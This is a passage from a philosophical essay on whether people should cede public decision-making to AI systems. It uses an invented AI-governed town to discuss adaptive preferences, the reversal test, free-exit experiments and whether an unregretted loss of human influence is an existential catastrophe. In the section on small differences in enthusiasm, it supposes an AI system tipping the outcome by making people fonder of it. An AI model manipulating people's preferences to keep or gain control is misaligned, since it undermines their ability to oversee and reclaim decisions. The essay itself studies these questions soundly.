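As a compromise between the earlier and later views, Pettigrew suggests in a later article that a person facing such a choice should treat herself as a group of past, present and future selves. She scores each option by taking a weighted average of the values these selves would place on it, with a weight for each self.

In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She has always valued a conservation officer's life at 6 and would still do so if she took that job. She has always valued a police officer's life at 2, but knows that if she joined the police she would come to value it at 18. If her future self has weight w, joining the police scores 2(1 − w) + 18w and conservation scores 6, so she should join the police if w is more than 1/4. If one past, one present and one future self get equal weight,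 w is 1/3 and she should join.

Pettigrew doesn't think she has to use equal weights. The same numbers could apply to someone choosing between reforming an oppressive society and learning to love it, and equal weights would favor learning to love it, the kind of conclusion he finds monstrous. He suggests that people may reasonably give less weight to future selves whose values are further from their present ones, though he doesn't think rationality requires this.

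His proposal concerns one person's life, but we can apply the same arithmetic to generations. Suppose present people value keeping their influence at 10 and ceding it to AI systems at 2. Later people will value keeping it at 4 and ceding it at 9, whichever happens. If present people have weight w, the scores are:

Keeping influence: 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w

Ceding influence: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

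Keeping wins only if w is greater than 5/13, or about 38%. The table shows the result if every generation counts equally and past people had the same values as present ones.

| Generations counted | Combined weight of past and present | Keeping | Ceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One present, one later | 1/2 | 7 | 5.5 |
| One present, two later | 1/3 | 6 | 6.7 |
| One past, one present, two later | 1/2 | 7 | 5.5 |
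| One past, one present, four later | 1/3 | 6 | 6.7 |

Counting a second later generation reverses the result, and also counting a past generation reverses it again. Pettigrew thinks it can be reasonable to give past selves some weight, for instance because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Similarly, people might feel they owe something to the generation that won them the vote. But if we keep adding later generations with equal weights, the result eventually favors ceding.

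Giving less weight to generations whose values are further from ours would prevent this, but Swiss men in 1959 could have discounted their grandchildren's views in the same way. Such discounting is also harder to justify between people than within one person's life. Aneri may care less about a future self whose values she dislikes, but later generations are other people, and their disagreement with us seems a poor reason to give them less weight.

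The sums also depend on a 9 meaning the same to every generation. That is a large assumption across a century, because people can change how they use satisfaction scales within a few years.

### When each path produces its own supporters

In the example so far, later people prefer ceding influence even if they grow up with it. They might instead prefer whatever they grew up with. Suppose people raised in self-governing towns value self-government at 9, and people raised with AI systems in charge value that arrangement at 9:

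Keeping influence: 10w + 9(1 − w)

Ceding influence: 2w + 9(1 − w)

The later generations add the same amount to both scores, so their approval cancels out. Keeping scores 8w higher, however small a weight present people have. Pettigrew reaches a similar result for Deborah. She would love either child equally, so her present preference for a child without the risk of cancer determines the choice, and she should wait.

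This shows only that we can't use later people's approval to choose between the paths when each path would produce equally strong approval. It doesn't show that keeping influence is better, because the same reasoning would have supported ceding it if present people had slightly preferred the convenience of AI.

A small difference in enthusiasm could change the result. If people raised with AI systems valued life with them at 10 instead of 9, keeping would win only if w was greater than 1/9. With equal weights, ceding would win once we counted more than eight later generations. An AI system could therefore change the result just by making people a little fonder of it. The case of Mary's fifth child is a good reason not to let such a small difference decide the result.

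The same difficulty affects the test of whether people judge a nudge legitimate. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people without forbidding anything. Pettigrew discusses an objection that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised in 2019. If a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed her values.

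### Judges who have lived both ways

John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. The retired councillor has known both kinds of council, so she seems to qualify, and she regrets the change.

But Paul's vampires have lived both ways too, and they all prefer being vampires. Living both lives isn't enough to judge between them if the second has changed a person's values. The retired councillor has the opposite problem, because she may be attached to the council of her youth.

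People who moved in opposite directions would make better judges as a group. Suppose 100 people move from self-governing towns to AI-run ones, and another 100 move the other way. If 80 in each group prefer the place where they now live, they may have adapted to it or chosen a town that suited them. If 80 in each group prefer self-government, adaptation can't explain it, because it would have led those who moved to AI-run towns to prefer AI rule. People who move are unusual, though, and there would be nobody to ask once AI ran every town.

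Some ways of life may also be impossible to compare by living them. The philosopher David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that part of living in a traditional community such as the Amish may be not knowing any other life. Someone who has lived another way can't recover that ignorance. The young councillor's ease with her job could likewise depend on never having known the job any other way. A change can also remove the concepts people need to describe what came before, as Jonathan Lear suggests happened to the Crow.

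### When people before and after agree

We can be more confident in a conclusion if people from before and after a change both reach it, especially if one group had reason to resist it. Suppose first-year residents enjoyed running their own affairs but concluded after a trial that the AI system governed better, and their grandchildren agreed. Growing up with the system could not explain the first group's view. Or suppose residents who had grown up comfortably with the system agreed with their grandparents that the council should draft its own budgets. Adaptation could not explain the younger group's view, though they might be idealising a council they never knew.

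Agreement between generations is evidence about which arrangement is better, and stronger evidence if they also agree on the reasons. If both say that the old council ignored the poorer streets, for example, a third party can check where it spent the money. Offering people a free way out, by contrast, tests whether they accept their present arrangement.

Even complete agreement about which arrangement is better may not settle which future to choose. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a restaurant offers two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less, and then you eat the ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet, but you should still choose the menu with the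 sorbet because you will enjoy it.

People in two possible futures, one self-governed and one ruled by AI, might agree that self-government is better, while those ruled by AI were much happier with life in general. It could then be reasonable to choose the AI future, but the people living in it would say that it lacked something worth having.

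## Tests for unwanted acceptance: reversal and free exit

People who grow up with AI systems in charge may say they want to keep it that way, and people today may say they want to go on deciding for themselves. Either group might prefer its arrangement only because it is used to it. One way to check is to ask people about a change in the opposite direction from the one they reject. The other is to offer them a free way out of their present arrangement and see whether they take it.

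### Favouring what we already have

Status quo bias is a mistaken preference for an option because it is the present one. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey in which Raymond Hartman and colleagues (1991) asked two groups of California electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and only 5.8% chose the reliable one. It is unlikely that so many people in both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

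Attachment to what we have isn't always a mistake. In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to swap, and about 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may simply have grown fond of their gifts. But that fondness is no reason to think one gift is better than the other.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a check for people who think that changing some quantity would make things worse overall:

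1. Ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse.
2. If they say yes, ask why the present amount is better than either a little more or a little less.
3. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

Most quantities can take many values, and very few of these are better than the values just above and below them. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few, so anyone who thinks it is should explain why. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people who think it would be bad to raise intelligence safely would also think it bad to lower it, but they can't say why today's level should be the best.

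There can be good reasons to keep the status quo. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement, even if the metric system is better, because changing would cost so much. Risk is also a good reason if a change's expected losses are greater than its expected gains. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a change may turn out better than expected as well as worse. The reversal test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to include the best value.

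Suppose people make 90% of a country's public decisions and AI systems make the rest. Someone who defends this share and thinks 80% would be bad can be asked whether it would be better if people made all the decisions, including when each traffic light should change. Anyone who says no has to explain why the current share is the right one.

His best answer is probably that a step down is harder to undo than a step up, because people lose the skills they would need to take decisions back. This is a good reason not to go down to 80%, but to justify staying below 100% he needs another argument, such as that people are too slow to control traffic lights. He could also accept that people should take back more decisions. Bostrom and Ord suggest that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass their test in this way, because he opposes giving parents more control over their children's traits and seems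 to think they already have too much.

The same test applies to people who are content to delegate. In the invented town's sixtieth year, the young councillor doesn't want the council to draft its own budgets, but she would also object to abolishing its choice among three prepared options. She therefore needs to explain why choosing from three options is exactly the right amount of human involvement. She could point to the cost of training officers, but that is a reason not to change now, and it doesn't make the present arrangement ideal.

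If the doctor is willing to abolish the choice, she passes. If she wants to keep it as a safeguard, she has given a reason, but she then has to explain how a council that hasn't rejected anything for eleven years protects anyone. The test doesn't apply to the shopkeeper, because he doesn't think a change in either direction would be bad.

Someone might also pass the reversal test by valuing a thing because it already exists. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we can have reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something slightly better. A defender of today's human share could apply this argument to self-government. But if the AI arrangement also had some value, the town's residents could apply it to that arrangement once it had lasted sixty years, so we can't use Cohen's argument to decide which of the two to prefer.

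### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord add a longer version to deal with transition costs and risk. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's intelligence slightly, and a safe, permanent gene therapy would raise it just enough to compensate. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. If it would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this, then raising intelligence would probably have been a good idea even without the poison. Anyone who decides against poisoning the water has already taken the costs and risks of higher intelligence into account.

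For public decisions, we can run the double reversal test in both directions. Suppose people make 60% of a town's decisions and a resident thinks any other share would be worse.

| | Illness among officers | A fault in the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened change in the human share | Down to 40% | Up to 80% |
| What the town does to keep it at 60% | Trains residents to make decisions | Buys another AI system |
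| What happens when the problem ends | The share will rise to 80% | The share will fall to 40% |
| What the resident has to decide | Whether to stop the trained residents from taking part | Whether to switch off one of the systems |

If she would let the trained residents continue but would switch off one of the AI systems, she has a reason to want people to make more decisions. If she would do the opposite, she has a reason to want them to make fewer. If she would leave things alone in both cases, she prefers 80% to 60% in one and 40% to 60% in the other, although she first said 60% was best. She may just be accepting whatever happens if nobody acts.

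I'd expect many people to give this last pair of answers, because neither outcome is as obviously bad as poisoning a water supply.

The double reversal test is therefore weaker here than in the case it was designed for, though it can still show people that their answers conflict.

### The experience machine in reverse

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a thought experiment about whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He expected people to refuse it, and philosophers have usually taken their refusal to mean that they value contact with reality.

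They might also refuse because they don't want to leave the life they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by telling students that they were already in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when he told them nothing about their real lives, 13% when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

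The Monaco result is the most striking, because half the students turned down wealth as well as reality. The prison result is much weaker evidence of attachment, since avoiding prison is a good reason to stay in the machine. The samples were also tiny. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports 24 students for each version, so the 13% was three people.

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students in New Zealand (84%) refused Nozick's original machine. Other students advised a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither was his status quo. About 55% recommended the machine.

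That is a difference of about 40 percentage points, but only some of it comes from removing the status quo. Weijers attributes 12 points to giving the stranger a past in both places, 12 to having people choose for a stranger rather than themselves, and 16 to removing other distractions in Nozick's story. Nearly all of the stranger's best experiences had also happened in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recommended reality.

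The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People seem to value reality, though many will give it up for enough pleasure.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that improves how life feels without cutting anyone off from the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. Because the pill is a different choice, the result is little evidence about status quo bias, but it suggests that people object less to a change that leaves their surroundings as they are. Gradual delegation to AI would be more like the pill than the machine.

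Reluctance to leave a machine can be reasonable, too. Basil Smith (2011) pointed out that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by leaving. To see how much relationships matter, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for them to enter a machine permanently, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% of them said yes.

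These experiments suggest that people give extra weight to the life they already have, partly because of the people in it. If the town's residents refused to go back to drafting budgets, that would be only weak evidence that the AI system was better. People today who refuse to hand decisions over to AI may be showing the same attachment.

### What a free exit has to offer

A costless exit is a real or imagined offer to leave an arrangement without penalty. It resembles Elster's test of whether an old preference returns when the option does, but it can also be offered to people who never had the option. If someone turns down a costless exit, we can treat the refusal as endorsement only if four conditions hold:

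- **Knowledge of the alternative.** She has to know what she would be leaving for. De Brigard's students could hardly make an informed choice about a real life he had not described.
- **A trial of it.** A description may not tell her what the other life is like, so she needs to live it for long enough to get past the awkward early period.
- **Retained skills.** She must be able to manage after leaving, or have time to learn. Otherwise she may refuse only because she would fail.
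- **Others to leave with.** If what she wants depends on other people, an offer to her alone isn't an offer of the thing she wants.

Real offers seldom meet all four conditions. Many Amish communities in North America give teenagers more freedom from about 16, before they decide whether to be baptised. Most choose baptism. They know something of the outside world and may have tried parts of it, but they usually left school at about 14, and their families and most of their friends are Amish. Leaving would be hard even for those who didn't prefer Amish life, so the high rate of baptism can't establish that many sincerely prefer it, though they may.

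### Paying to leave and paying to keep control

Giving something up for a while can change how much people value it. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users in the United States to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Users who left freed about an hour a day, knew less about the news and reported slightly greater well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the experiment, they were using the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group, and they wanted less money to give it up again.

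The users had therefore originally demanded more money to leave Facebook than it would be worth to them after a month without it. The researchers included only people who would leave for $102 or less, so those most attached to Facebook might have reacted differently. The users also left while most of their friends stayed.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) measured how much it matters whether other users stay, in an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students. On average, TikTok users wanted to be paid $59 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while others stayed. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to deactivate. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

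Many students were using a platform that they would have preferred nobody to use, even though the first set of figures, taken alone, suggests that they greatly valued both platforms. They stayed because being the only one to leave was worse. Similarly, a firm might refuse to be the only one to stop using AI and still vote for a rule that made all its competitors stop.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) tested whether people value control for its own sake by letting participants either keep the right to make a decision or delegate it to a partner. They found the point at which each participant was indifferent between the two, then asked her to value the possible payoffs from each option as plain lotteries, with no decision to make. A participant who cared only about money would have valued both lotteries equally. On average, participants valued the lottery that matched delegating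 about 17% more, so they had been giving up that much to stay in control.

This is better evidence than a survey, because participants had to give up money to keep control. But they held the right to decide at the start, so part of what they paid could reflect attachment to something they already had. The decisions were also their own and involved small sums, and someone who would pay to keep control of those might pay nothing to keep one vote among 40,000.

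### Why staying proves less than leaving

Residents who have adapted to the AI system will probably turn down even an offer that meets all four conditions. A refusal is therefore less informative than a wish to leave, which adaptation would have made less likely.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system suits a given resident. If it suits her, there is a 2% chance that she will ask to leave. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance, because most people in that position have adapted. When she asks to leave, the chance that the system doesn't suit her rises from 50% to 91%:

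(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.91

When she stays, it falls only to 45%:

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.45

People may also want to leave a system that suits them. They may be nostalgic for a council that never existed, or want change for its own sake. If 15% of the residents whom the system suits also ask to leave for such reasons, the chance that it doesn't suit someone rises to only 57% when they ask to leave. A trial of the alternative helps, because people who have idealised it are likely to be disappointed.

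### An exit offer for the town

In the sixtieth year, the town could borrow officers from a neighbour that still drafts its own budgets to train local people. For the next eight years, the council would alternate yearly between drafting the budget itself and using the AI system. Like the stranger in Weijers's experiment, residents would have spent half of this period under each arrangement, so neither would be the obvious default.

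The regional government would cover the extra costs and any serious mistakes, so that taxes and services stayed about the same. People with no stake in the result would write the descriptions of both arrangements, without using the system. Residents would vote in secret before and after the trial, with no option marked as the present one. The result would bind the whole town. Each resident would also say whether she would accept a free move to the neighbouring town if nobody else went.

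| Result | Most likely meaning | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Most choose the AI system in both votes | They accept it and the trial gave them no reason to change | They judged the trial by preferences the system had shaped |
| Most choose the AI system, then self-drafting | They had accepted it without knowing the alternative | Novelty, which another vote some years later could rule out |
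| Most choose self-drafting, then the AI system | They endorse the system after trying what they thought they wanted | The new officers were still inexperienced |
| Most choose self-drafting in both votes | They had not wanted the system but could not easily leave it | Loyalty to an idea of self-government, whatever the results |
| Most choose self-drafting, but few would move alone | They want to leave together | They want to stay near their homes and friends |
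| Older residents choose self-drafting and younger ones the AI system | The generations have different reference points | Older residents are nostalgic, or younger ones have adapted |
| Few people vote | They don't care who drafts the budget | They don't believe the vote will change anything |

The strongest evidence for the AI system would come from residents who voted to leave it, tried self-drafting and voted to go back. Adaptation can't easily explain their return, because it had not stopped them from wanting to leave. If many residents voted for the system both times, that would be weaker evidence, and the town would learn more by asking people for their reasons.

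If older and younger residents disagreed, a majority vote would decide what the town did next but not which group was right. The town could repeat the offer once the younger residents had drafted a few budgets themselves. It would have to keep some trained officers in the meantime so that the next offer still allowed free exit.

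## Whether a loss nobody regrets can be a catastrophe, and who may say so

Suppose the town repeats its exit offer several times, and after every trial nearly everyone votes to keep the AI system. The town then lets its last trained officers retire. Every other town in the world does the same, the AI systems continue to govern well, and nobody regrets it. Whether this could still be a catastrophe depends partly on what makes a life go well.

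### What three theories of well-being imply

Hedonists think only pleasure and suffering make a life go better or worse. If the residents are as happy as they seem, a hedonist will say they are doing well, regardless of who decides where the school goes. She would think they had lost something only if they would have been happier governing themselves, or if their happiness is unlikely to last.

Desire theorists think people's lives go better when they get what they want, even if they don't know whether they have got it. If the young councillor wants to run the town and believes that she does, but the system decides everything, she isn't getting what she wants, although she feels no frustration. The shopkeeper doesn't care who runs the town, so on the simplest desire theory he has lost nothing.

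That theory awkwardly implies that losing a desire is as good as satisfying it. Baber avoids this by counting only informed preferences. Residents could prefer self-government without ever having wanted it, just as a student who takes Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may really prefer Sanskrit. But Baber also thinks autonomy is valuable only as a means of getting people what they prefer. If well-informed residents who had tried both arrangements chose the AI system, her theory would imply that they were better off with it.

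Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists often include knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. These theorists can say the contented residents lack something, but if the residents have closer friendships and know more than their ancestors did, their lives could still be better overall.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined a perfectly good despot, a man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He argued that people with no say in public affairs stop thinking seriously about them, and that both their minds and their concern for others suffer. This prediction could be wrong, because such people might keep their minds active by bringing up children or studying science for its own sake.

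### Misfortunes that people cannot feel

Nagel (1970) argues in *Death* that what you don't know can hurt you. In his view, a man whose friends despise him behind his back suffers a misfortune even if he never finds out. Nagel thinks finding out would make the man unhappy because the betrayal was already bad for him.

Nagel then imagines that a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, and that a carer satisfies all his remaining desires. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune for him, although he doesn't mind it. But the intelligent adult has gone, and we don't pity a real infant in the same condition, so "who is there to pity?" Nagel answers that we can pity the man himself if we consider who he was and who he could be now, as well as the state he is in.

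Nagel's argument is a strong reply to hedonists, and it applies most directly to people who live through a change. A councillor who once argued over every budget and now never thinks about the council has lost something by Nagel's standard. He has lost far less than the injured man, since he can still think, work and love.

Nagel's argument is less clear about people born later. He says blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for people if it were their natural condition. The young councillor has never had real influence over the town's plans, so she may be like the mole. But Nagel also doubts that a bad thing stops being bad because it is normal. If everyone were certain to die after six months of agony, the agony would be no less unpleasant. He leaves open whether the normal limits of human life are misfortunes.

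The comparison with a mole also fits the councillor badly, because she could have learned to draft budgets if the town had kept its officers. But the comparison would fit her descendants better the longer the arrangement lasted. Uncomfortably, the same powerlessness would then gradually stop being a misfortune just because people had lived with it longer.

We could avoid this by saying that humanity suffers the loss, since it existed before the change and could have kept governing itself. Nagel doesn't make this claim. He holds that a loss needs an identifiable subject, so Beethoven's childlessness was no misfortune for the children he never had. Humanity exists and has a history, but it is doubtful that anything can be bad for humanity without being bad for some human being.

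### Freedom under a kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's complaint about domination, meaning the power to interfere in another person's choices, applies equally to people born after the change. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) defends the Roman view that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes. The slave does as he likes only because his master lets him. Pettit compares this to walking through open doors past a doorkeeper who could shut any of them.

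People under a master's power don't become free by learning to like it or by winning the master over. If liking it were enough, a prisoner could free himself by coming to enjoy prison. *Freedom*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, recalls Mary Wollstonecraft's description of wives who ingratiated themselves with their husbands. A wife who did this well enough might never face interference, but Philip Pettit denies that she would be free.

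Pettit objects to the slave's dependence on another person's will, and his objection would hold even if the master were certain to stay kind. That the kindness might end is also a good practical reason to worry.

By this standard, the AI system does not dominate the town as long as residents can dismiss it whenever they like. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which applies Pettit's ideas to government by a superintelligent AI system, argues that a formal right to override the system is not enough if people can't use it in practice. Legislators can keep an independent central bank in check partly because they can change its mandate, and sometimes do. If people are powerless because the AI system is so much more capable than they are, replacing officials or rewriting the rules won't help.

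Pettit's theory has a gap here, though. He thinks only an agent, such as a person or company, can control someone in the way that makes her unfree. Poverty or sexist norms matter to him because they put some people in the power of others. If the town's AI system isn't an agent, its supplier might still dominate the town. But if thousands of such systems ran the world without anyone directing them, people could be powerless even though no agent controlled them.

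Other philosophers doubt that domination is what matters. *Digital Domination* (2025) defends Pettit's kind of freedom for the age of AI but cites Ian Carter for the opposing case. Carter thinks a master who is very unlikely to interfere takes away very little freedom. Niko Kolodny argues that people object more fundamentally to standing below another person than to being dominated, a challenge Pettit discusses in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). If Kolodny is right, residents may have less to complain about under an AI system that puts no person above any other.

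Even if Pettit is right, unfreedom need not be a catastrophe. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further and argues that if people became "happy slaves" to AI and let it choose their dinners, jobs, partners and votes, their lives would lose all coherent subjective meaning. But people whose lives felt meaningless would probably have something to regret, so this is more a reason to doubt that they would stay happy than an account of what happy people would have lost.

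### Potential that nobody misses

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, whether or not anyone misses it. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, describing it as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to the EA Forum, an effective altruism website, he divides these dystopias into three types: undesired if nobody living there wants them, enforced if some do, and desired if most do. He therefore allows for a catastrophe that most people living in it approve of.

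The EA Forum's example of a desired dystopia is Bostrom's idea of a brilliant civilisation of digital minds that have no conscious experience. These minds might insist that their lives were worth living, but nobody would be there to benefit. The town's residents are conscious and happy, which makes their case much harder. According to the site, classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, might even count a world as a dystopia if everyone in it permanently lived as well as the most privileged people do today, because far more happiness might have been possible.

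Suppose the best future humanity could reach is worth 1,000 units, and a comfortable AI-run world is worth 50. If people lock in the comfortable world, they lose 95% of the possible value, however pleasant their lives are. But if self-governing people would probably have reached 40, giving up their influence improved their prospects. And if AI systems would reach 900, a utilitarian should welcome handing over control.

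By contrast, when Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment a loss of potential, they mean that humanity would lose "the ability to direct economic resources toward their chosen ends". On that view, people would lose their potential even in the future worth 900, because they could no longer choose that future or any other. The definition of existential catastrophe can't settle this disagreement, since it doesn't specify whether humanity's potential is to reach a good future or to choose its own.

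### Why a hedonist might still worry

People without influence can't correct a later turn for the worse. This argument from insecurity gives even a hedonist a reason to care about influence, because people would suffer if their AI systems began to neglect them. Past governments and economies did terrible things, but those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. That limit might disappear if AI systems could run everything without people.

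How much risk a hedonist should accept depends on how much happier the AI system makes people. Suppose a year of life is worth 7 under self-government, 8 under an AI system that behaves well, and 2 if it turns bad, which nobody can reverse. The two arrangements are equally good if the system behaves well for five-sixths of the time:

8 × 5/6 + 2 × 1/6 = 7

Doing better than that over a century would require a yearly chance of a bad turn below about 0.38%, and over a thousand years, below about 0.038%, or 1 in 2,600. Nobody could confirm such a small risk from a few decades of good behaviour.

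The calculation assumes that self-government carries no such risk, but people can also do permanent damage, for instance in a nuclear war. If they are more likely than AI systems to do so, the argument from insecurity favours the AI systems.

### The case against calling it a catastrophe

If every loss must be a loss to someone, it is hard to say who has lost something here. The younger residents don't feel wronged, and most of them would not have existed if the town had kept its officers. The retired councillor had a complaint, but she died long ago, and her disappointment alone was not a catastrophe for humanity. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who denies that the loss is a catastrophe can ask who in the contented town is in a position to reject anything.

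People today may be horrified by such a future, but their horror does little to prove that it would be a catastrophe. A thirteenth-century monk would have been horrified to learn that most people in his part of Europe would one day stop praying. Few of them regret it, and they don't take his horror as a reason to start again. He might have replied that without prayer they couldn't see what they had lost. Defenders of self-government make much the same argument about the town.

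People can also have good reasons to leave public affairs to others. In an 1819 lecture, the political writer Benjamin Constant argued that citizens of ancient republics valued their share in power, but that modern people care more about their private lives and sensibly leave government to representatives. Residents who no longer have to attend planning meetings can spend the time with their children. But Constant warned against giving up a share in power too easily, mainly because private freedom would then be unsafe, and also because he thought taking part in politics improved people.

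Opponents can object that "catastrophe" should mean an outcome that someone has reason to lament. An IEET essay on the future of humanity calls adaptive preference formation our "primary existential risk", because people come to want whatever world they think most likely. But people have adapted in this way to many earlier technologies, and if every such change is a catastrophe, we can no longer use the word to identify which ones to prevent.

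Defenders of the wider use can reply that someone may have reason to lament a loss without lamenting it. The man with the mind of an infant has such a reason but can no longer understand it, but the doctor in the town understands everything relevant and still approves. Anyone who tells her that she lives in a catastrophe would have to show that influence is worth more than everything she has gained, and none of the arguments above shows that. Those arguments are more persuasive about residents who have never been able to make the comparison.

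### Judging that people are badly off and making them change

Someone who thinks the residents are badly off may still have no right to interfere. Interfering could be paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good without their consent. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force to prevent harm to others, but not to make a competent adult better off, though it may reason or plead with him. On this view, outsiders who thought the doctor mistaken may publish their reasons, but they may not switch off the system to improve her life.

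Mill allowed an exception for people who don't know what they are doing. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later called this kind of interference soft paternalism. It could justify delaying a vote to abolish the last officers' posts until the young councillor had read what that would mean, but it would not justify overruling her after that.

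Several measures that might protect residents' influence restrict nobody. Opening the archive to everyone gives residents information, and a trial of self-drafting that residents vote for has their consent. Taxing the shopkeeper to pay for officers he doesn't want is paternalistic if the aim is to make his life better, but not if it is to protect neighbours who want a say or children who may want one later.

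Mill's principle is also hard to apply to a decision that binds a whole town. If the majority keeps the system, people who want to govern themselves have to live under it, and if the majority abolishes it, the doctor has to live without it. Since neither choice leaves everyone alone, residents have to settle the matter by some fair procedure.

Mill's own career shows how judgements of this kind can lead to force. He worked for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and he excluded from his principle both children and what he called "backward" societies, where he thought despotism was legitimate if it improved them. An outside power could use similar reasoning to force self-government on a contented town, and an AI company could use it to take over a badly run town that governs itself.

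### A choice that ends further choice

Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We normally let a man decide about his own life because we value his freedom, but a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that freedom. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". His remedy is mild, since the law does not punish the man for signing and simply lets him leave.

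Others have doubted that such a choice is special. Robert Nozick thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. People also make other irreversible choices, such as being sterilised, and most of us think they are entitled to. Feinberg suggested a more practical reason for refusing to enforce a slavery contract, which is that courts can't reliably tell whether someone made it voluntarily. It would be at least as hard to tell whether a town that had taken its advice from an AI system for decades was choosing voluntarily.

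Residents who hand their public decisions to an AI system give up much less than a slave does. They can still marry, travel and change jobs. Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery applies most strongly to the last step, when residents give up any means of taking the decisions back. Until then, they are delegating and can learn from the results.

Even if people may give up their own freedom for good, it doesn't follow that they may give up their grandchildren's. In 1689, the English Parliament submitted "themselves, their heirs and posterities" to William and Mary for ever. Edmund Burke appealed to this promise a century later, and Thomas Paine replied that no generation owns those that follow. Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that laws and constitutions should expire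 after that long unless people renewed them.

But every generation shapes the next. Mill himself called the existing generation "master both of the training and the entire circumstances of the generation to come". Parents who preserve self-government and teach their children to value it are also choosing for them. Those children can still hand self-government to AI systems later, but children who grow up without it may be unable to get it back.

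### Who could judge

Anyone with good reasons may say that the contented town has suffered a catastrophe, just as anyone may say that a contented friend has made a mistake. Deciding what the town should do about it, however, requires authority over other people. The obvious candidates for making either the judgment or the decision all have serious defects.

| Judge | Advantage | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
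| People today | They know what having influence is like | They are used to it and can only imagine life without it |
| Later people | They know what life under AI systems is like | The arrangement has shaped what they want |
| Citizens' assemblies | Ordinary people hear evidence from both sides before deciding | Whoever picks the witnesses can influence the result |
| Experts | They can estimate risks and what it would cost to go back | They have no special knowledge of what influence is worth, and some work for companies that sell AI |
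| An impartial theory | It need not favour any generation | Theories disagree, and people have to choose one |

Ireland used a citizens' assembly to advise on abortion. Between 2016 and 2017, 99 members of the public, chaired by a judge, heard evidence and recommended changing the constitution. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Because the electorate made the decision, the assembly's members never had to claim that they knew better than everyone else. In the town's sixtieth year, though, the AI system would probably prepare the evidence for a similar assembly.

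The candidates can also help with different questions. Experts can say whether a town could still train new officers, and later residents can describe what life is like without them. A theory can help people see that their reasons conflict. Whether influence is worth what people give up for it is a question for those who will live with the answer, including people not yet born.

### While the loss is still reversible

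People who disagree about whether a loss nobody regrets can be a catastrophe can still agree on keeping it reversible. A hedonist wants a way back in case the AI systems turn bad. Baber wants people to have options and information. Pettit wants them to be able to dismiss whoever governs them, and Mill would refuse to hold them to a promise never to try. Someone who follows Ord will want to avoid locking in a future that falls far short of what was possible. Even those who give today's values no special authority have some reason to agree, because later people may learn something that makes them want to change course.

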